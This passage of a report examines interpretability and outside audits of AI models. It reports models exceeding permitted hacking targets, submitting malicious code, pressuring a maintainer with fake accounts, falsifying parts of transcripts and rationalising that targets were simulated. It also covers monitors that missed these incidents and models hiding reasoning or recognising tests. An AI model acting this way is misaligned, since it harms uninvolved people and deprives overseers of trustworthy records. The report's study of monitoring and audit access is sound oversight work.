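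Anthropic says the activation results for Mythos 5 are inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggest a mismatch between what the model wrote and its internal state. It trusts the model's written reasoning and follow-up answers more, because researchers have the most experience with them. But both rely on the model's account of itself, which the investigation had found to be biased.

#### What the investigation changed

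The investigation led Anthropic to drop its claim that the incidents were mainly operational failures. It now attributes them partly to biased reasoning and to recklessness in pursuit of a task. Activations played at most a small part in this change, since the edited transcripts and the separate copies of the model already supported the new account.

The timing also suggests that the activation tools did not prompt the first changes in practice. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published on 31 August while its in-depth analysis was still under way, named almost the same two problems and described changes the company had already made. Anthropic has since added tests based on the incidents, including a misconfigured exercise that has no solution within the permitted targets. Someone could have designed that test from a description of what happened, without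 the activation tools.

Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic says this is because it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. Activation tools can do little about such a gap because they show what a model computes while it processes a particular input. An auditor who never creates the right situation has no relevant activations to read.

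The incidents showed that better activation tools could be useful for monitoring models. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitors also treated the model's claims that everything was simulated as true. Other safeguards would have stopped the incident, including the classifiers that screen released models for cyberattacks. A monitor that read activations would not depend on the model's written argument, but the NLA results are too weak to show that it would have flagged the incident.

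The developer chose the methods and wrote up the results in all of this work. Anthropic has signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and has released the full Mythos 5 transcript. Outsiders can use the transcript to check the arguments based on its text, but they can't repeat the activation analyses without access to the model.

### The UK institute's test

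A separate incident allows a rough comparison between a developer's methods and an outsider's. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, which AISI (2026) describes, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

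AISI published its own investigation on the same day as Anthropic's. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran the model in simulated copies of the test, studied its actions and reasoning, and asked it questions. They found that it often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

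AISI's researchers reached these findings through replications, transcripts and questions, and the findings closely resemble Anthropic's conclusions about the PyPI incident. This suggests that outside investigators can learn a great deal about such an incident without reading activations. However, they can't use these methods to determine whether a model that gives an invalid reason also represents the correct one internally.

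Transcripts can also be unreliable because agents can falsify them. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) discusses the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's outside investigators, who worked mainly from transcripts, found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of interpretability or activations, and OpenAI's own report had none either. Activation records might have helped identify the falsified passages, but only if someone had saved the activations or run the model again.

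### Tracing unwanted behaviour to training examples

Knowing what a model was computing when it misbehaved doesn't reveal where the behaviour came from. Anthropic searched its training data for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning but found no single cause. Goodfire had more success with a simpler problem in Olmo, a family of open models from the non-profit research institute Ai2.

In preference training, developers show a model pairs of responses to the same prompt and train it to favour the better one. Ai2's preference data for Olmo 3 improved the model's general abilities but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as a request for dangerous instructions framed as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of this increase in compliance to pairs in which the preferred response encouraged the model to comply and the rejected one discouraged it from answering.

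Such examples are easy to understand individually but hard to find among hundreds of thousands. Goodfire's method, called predictive data debugging, predicts before a full training run which behaviours a dataset will strengthen or weaken. Goodfire's researchers then tested targeted changes intended to restore the refusals without losing the other improvements. They could compare the results with Ai2's official models because Ai2 publishes the data, training recipes and intermediate versions of the model.

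Once Ai2 or Goodfire knew that refusals had weakened, a simpler approach would have been to ask a language model to search the data for pairs that rewarded harmful answers. The interpretability method has a clearer advantage for behaviours that nobody thought to test. It found a group of prompts asking for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. Preference training had made Olmo more willing to write these stories. This behaviour is harmless, but a developer would be just as unlikely to have a test for an equally unexpected dangerous one.

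This method is closer to ordinary debugging than most work on activations, because it identifies particular training examples that a developer can remove or change. The experiments, on a model that Ai2 had already released, show that the method can suggest repairs. It would have a practical effect when a developer used those suggestions to change the training data for its next model.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

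The incident investigations helped change what Anthropic's interpretability researchers work on. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to focus on a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, it has moved towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier.

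The team now focuses on detecting misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also still does basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training. Lindsey writes that incident investigations are well suited to interpretability because they often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team put a lot of effort into both the PyPI investigation and the one into the UK institute's test, so it has an interest in this work appearing useful.

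Another reason is that written reasoning may become less informative. Developers currently learn a lot from the steps that models write out before they answer. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model can plan an attack without writing the plan down, a monitor that reads only its text will have less evidence of the plan. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

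This is a good argument for working on activation tools, but it doesn't show that they are ready. In the PyPI investigation, Anthropic trusted written reasoning more than its activation results. If written reasoning becomes less informative, the company will have to rely more on activation evidence. Lindsey therefore describes evaluating, improving and deploying white-box monitoring as urgent. To evaluate it, researchers need cases where they already know what a model is concealing. In the published exercises with planted behaviours, white-box tools have not yet shown a clear advantage.

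## Access, cost and research incentives

Anthropic could examine the activations of Claude Mythos 5 because it owns the model. A bank or hospital that rents a closed model sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back. It can alter the input and compare the answers, but it can't train a probe or an SAE, or steer the model. Orgad and colleagues point out that worries about the most powerful models motivate much interpretability research, yet most of the methods work only on open-weight models.

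A customer can run an open-weight model instead of the closed one, or alongside it, as Rakuten does. This is enough for a monitor that looks for phone numbers in a message. But Llama's activations can't show why a different company's model gave a particular answer. Many British financial firms already only partly understand the models they buy.

### What white-box access adds to an audit

Outside auditors, like customers, can't examine a model's internals unless the developer gives them access. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that this "white-box" access lets auditors attack a model more effectively, retrain it and study how it works.

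Suppose an auditor is looking for a string of 20 tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000, that makes a chat model comply with harmful requests. There are a million ways to replace one token in the string. With black-box access, the auditor has to test each replacement with a separate prompt. An auditor who can compute gradients can roughly estimate how well all million would work in a single calculation, then test the few hundred most promising. If this search finds nothing, the auditor has better grounds to believe the model is hard to attack.

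Retraining helps show whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or has only learned not to use it. If the ability returns after brief training on a few examples, the model probably had it all along. This matters most for a model whose weights might be published or stolen.

White-box access also allows an auditor to test the parts of a system separately. A chat service usually combines a model with filters, and an outside tester may not be able to tell which of them caused a refusal. If the refusals came only from the filters, anyone who got past them would reach a model with no safeguards of its own.

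Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results, which they call outside-the-box access. In Anthropic's exercise with a hidden goal, the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and the most effective tools in AuditBench were essentially black-box methods. So for now, the case for white-box access rests more on the stronger attacks and retraining it allows than on reading activations.

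That could change as models get better at recognising tests. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues that a deceptive model could behave well whenever it noticed an evaluation, so outside evaluators need deeper access. Such access would allow experiments like Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5. An outsider with only a chat window could have seen the model write that it was being tested, but could not have suppressed that recognition to see what changed.

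Developers worry that auditors with this much access could leak or copy a model. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the developer's premises, or through an interface that runs their experiments without releasing the weights. OpenAI has now tried having auditors work on its premises.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

Outside testers used to get much less access. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had given them early checkpoints (copies saved during development) of its o3 model and the final candidates. It reported their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which left OpenAI to decide what was relevant.

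For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer provided its most capable internal models and the models' unedited written reasoning. The developers also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally, and approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the most severe risks may come from models a company uses internally, long before release. Apollo, which tests models for covert behaviour, also notes that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

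In September 2026, after details of that attack became public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Anthropic had made a similar pledge. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI then published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix findings before publication.

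On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. The table gives the scope of each assessment, based on OpenAI's descriptions as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Organisation | What it will examine | What it will have access to |
|---|---|---|
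| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to monitor and debug them | Model internals, which it will analyse with its own platform |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records |
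| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, transcripts and safety documents |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. OpenAI and METR have also reached a preliminary agreement on a separate test of the company's monitors.

#### Working conditions and publication

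Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published detailed terms for its assessment at OpenAI. Its staff will spend six weeks there from early December, using devices that OpenAI provides. OpenAI must approve each person and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. The assessors can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If the assessors disagree with the decision, they can appeal to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

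Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI will see the report before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the board committee will receive the full version. If the assessors find a serious problem in one of these models, the public will not learn of it, even though Apollo considers internal use one of the main sources of risk.

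According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months. Under the publication terms quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

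Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend. If the gap appears in the logs, Apollo can report it. If it doesn't and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. Both organisations have kept the right to explain such restrictions publicly. Readers will know that evidence is missing, but they may not know how much it matters.

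#### The gap between the promise and the programme

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can point out what an assessor has missed.

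OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access, and calls the pilot a first step towards a more complete assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which OpenAI set up voluntarily, but does not think it meets Altman's commitment.

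The criticism seems right about the promise, since few employees can speak only to approved colleagues and read no internal messages. But the programme gives outsiders material they rarely had before, such as transcripts and checkpoints from inside a training run.

It does less to give outsiders access to activations. Only Goodfire's assessment centres on model internals, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks the assessment looks much like contract work. It is unclear whether Apollo and METR's access to a checkpoint includes permission to read or change its activations.

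Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. For example, a developer could give an auditor access to every activation in a model and still release the model on schedule, whatever the auditor found.

### Computing, storage and skilled staff

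Even with full access, an auditor or engineer has to pay for the work. A model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer produces about 188,000 activations for every token. Storing them at two bytes each takes 377 kilobytes per token, or 377 gigabytes for a million tokens. The text of those tokens takes up about four megabytes, so a company that wanted to keep activations for later investigations, as it keeps transcripts, would need roughly 90,000 times as much storage.

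The company could save the activations from a single layer, which would cut the total to about eight gigabytes, but someone would have to choose the right layer in advance. Or it could save only the text and rerun the model when something went wrong. That is much cheaper when incidents are rare, but it works only if the company has kept the exact version of the model and everything the model read.

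Training SAEs takes additional compute. Each of the larger SAEs for Gemma 2 9B has 131,000 features, with 3,584 encoder weights and as many decoder weights per feature, or about 940 million weights in total. Each SAE covers only one of the model's 42 layers. SAEs of this size for every layer would have more than four times as many weights as the model itself, and a new model needs new SAEs.

Methods that only alter the input avoid these costs but need another run of the model for every altered version. Hundreds of runs are practical for a lender's small credit model but much harder to justify for a chat assistant. Probes remain the exception in needing little compute, which helps explain why they were the first activation tools to reach routine use at several companies.

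The work also requires people who are hard to find. According to Orgad and colleagues, users have to understand a model's internals and know specialised software libraries, so people outside the field rarely adopt the methods, especially when something simpler exists. Apollo's pilot, with six people for four months, amounts to two person-years of work on one part of one developer's safety claims.

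Even people who know the field have trouble choosing methods and settings. The 34 respondents in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues named 40 different methods between them, and 23.5% did not know which method to use, while 26.5% were unsure how to set its parameters. LIME, for example, fits its small model to cases near the one it explains, and the user has to decide how near. Someone training an SAE has to decide how many features may be active at once. Each setting can change the explanation, and often there is no accepted test for which setting is right.

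#### Explanations that nobody can act on

A correct explanation can also reach someone who has no power to act on it. Suppose a loan officer sees from an attribution that a model penalises soldiers for moving house often. The officer can't retrain the model, and the supplier's data scientists, who can, never see the officer's notes. If the software has no way to report the problem, the fault goes uncorrected.

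Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that designers should specify what an explanation allows someone to change, who may change it, and how the change gets back into the model. Research on human-computer interaction supports this, finding that explanations can frustrate users who have no control. LinkedIn's sales staff did not have this problem because they could call a customer without anyone's permission.

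Legal liability is another barrier in medicine. Orgad and colleagues note that clinicians face severe penalties for errors, so they are unlikely to act on an explanation they don't understand, even if it is correct. Hospitals would have to train them first, and few experiments so far suggest that the training would improve their decisions.

### What researchers get rewarded for

Academic researchers get little credit for the work needed to turn a promising method into dependable software, test it with users and maintain it. After presenting a new method in a conference paper, they usually gain more from writing another paper than from fixing bugs in the first one's code. This may be why some of the software libraries that Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees relied on had not been maintained.

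Moshkovitz and colleagues measured what researchers publish by having a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers. The papers came from the 2023 and 2024 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences.

| What the paper did | Share of 617 papers |
|---|---|
| Proposed a new method | 77% |
| Claimed to test faithfulness | 56% |
| Emphasised theory | about 20% |
| Proposed a new way to measure explanations | about 17% |
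| Gave a formal definition of its goal | 11% |
| Included a user study | 11% |

Many interpretability methods are supposed to find "concepts" that people can understand, but come with no definition of a concept. Without one, neither a potential buyer nor a researcher who doubts the method can write a test for whether it works. Counterfactual explanations are easier to test because they have a precise goal, which is to find the smallest feasible change that would reverse a decision. A bank can check whether a product does this.

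The research also focuses on different data and methods from most established use. Of the papers, 46% had applications in computer vision and 26% in language, while credit models use tabular data. Feature attribution was a topic of 18% of the papers, but most of the practitioners surveyed had used it. Some of this difference is desirable, since researchers should work on unsolved problems and attribution for small tables is fairly mature. But it means many new methods are for models on which few organisations yet use interpretability tools.

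The percentages are rough. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22, so the model's true rate of agreement with them could plausibly be from about 70% to 96%. Errors distort small percentages most. If the model wrongly reported a user study in 6% of the papers without one and missed no real ones, the true share of papers with user studies would be about 5% instead of 11%. The same error rate would barely change the 77%.

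The figures also don't prove that incentives are to blame. Researchers may keep proposing new methods because the old ones don't work well enough. There is no comparison with other branches of machine learning, where new methods may be just as common.

#### Barriers listed by Orgad and colleagues

Orgad and colleagues argue that conferences accept interpretability papers that offer a new method without an application, and that reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". They concede that other machine-learning researchers face similar incentives. But a new image classifier has to beat previous ones on an accepted benchmark, and interpretability has few benchmarks that everyone accepts.

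Without such a benchmark, weak research practices can persist. Researchers often study small models and simplified tasks, such as predicting a single next token, although real users ask for whole answers. They also often leave out comparisons with simpler baselines.

Orgad and colleagues also report on a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, where reviewers flagged 21.8% of the submitted papers as not actionable enough. That is a high share for papers submitted to a workshop on this subject, but a paper was counted even if only one reviewer flagged it.

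#### Whether interpretability papers change other work

One way to test the complaint is to look at how other researchers use the results, as Mosbach and colleagues (2024) did for language research. They mapped citations among more than 185,000 papers and surveyed 138 researchers. Other researchers cited interpretability work often and considered it important, and many new methods built on its findings. But the most influential papers from outside the field tended to cite it without being driven by it.

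Orgad and colleagues, who include Mosbach, describe the result more pessimistically, saying that the influence is mostly conceptual and that most citations don't credit a change in training, model design or evaluation. Both descriptions fit a field that gives other researchers ideas and vocabulary more often than tools. Citations can also understate influence, as when an engineer at an AI company uses a finding and publishes nothing, or overstate it, as when an academic cites a paper out of politeness.

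### The case for exploratory research

The researcher David Bau defends curiosity-driven work, arguing that nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues summarise this view and give several examples that support it. Researchers trying to explain how language models learn from examples in a prompt discovered "induction heads", parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next. The discovery later influenced the design of Mamba, a different kind of language model. Another group extracted unfamiliar concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

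However, people remember such examples because they succeeded, and Orgad and colleagues admit that successful applications are a relatively small part of the literature. The examples can't show how much exploratory work a successful application takes.

A related defence is that deep learning advanced through trial and error, with theory following later. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, the accuracy of a model's predictions, and that explanations have no equivalent. This reply is weaker for methods whose performance on a task can be measured. AxBench, for example, scores detection and steering, and results like these helped persuade Google DeepMind's team to cut back on SAEs. The reply is stronger for explanations meant for doctors or loan applicants, where measuring progress requires slow experiments with people.

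The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Moshkovitz and colleagues direct their criticism mainly at methods meant to help users, and exempt research on a model's internals whose main aim is scientific understanding. It seems fair to judge a paper by its claims. Researchers who claim their method will help radiologists should test it with radiologists, but a study of induction heads doesn't need a test with users.

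### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

Weak incentives in universities would matter less if companies would pay for interpretability tools, and at least one AI developer seems willing to. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke several times with Goodfire in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. According to Mowshowitz, Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell.

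The talks are good evidence of demand, because OpenAI sought help explaining what its models had done even though it already had its own researchers and full access to the models.

They are much weaker evidence that Goodfire's tools work, because a buyer also pays for scarce staff, for research that may succeed later and perhaps for keeping both away from competitors. If OpenAI thought there was only a 10% chance that Goodfire would learn to explain large models properly, but that this would be worth $60 billion, the expected value would be $6 billion. That would be enough to justify the price even though OpenAI expected the research to fail. A company in a security crisis may also pay more than it otherwise would.

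A purchase after a fair comparison would be more informative. For instance, a developer might test Goodfire's probes against a language model that reads the same transcripts, then buy the probes. Goodfire's work inside OpenAI could provide this kind of evidence if its findings lead researchers to change a training run and OpenAI publishes what they changed. But Goodfire sells the tools it is using there, and OpenAI recently considered buying the company.
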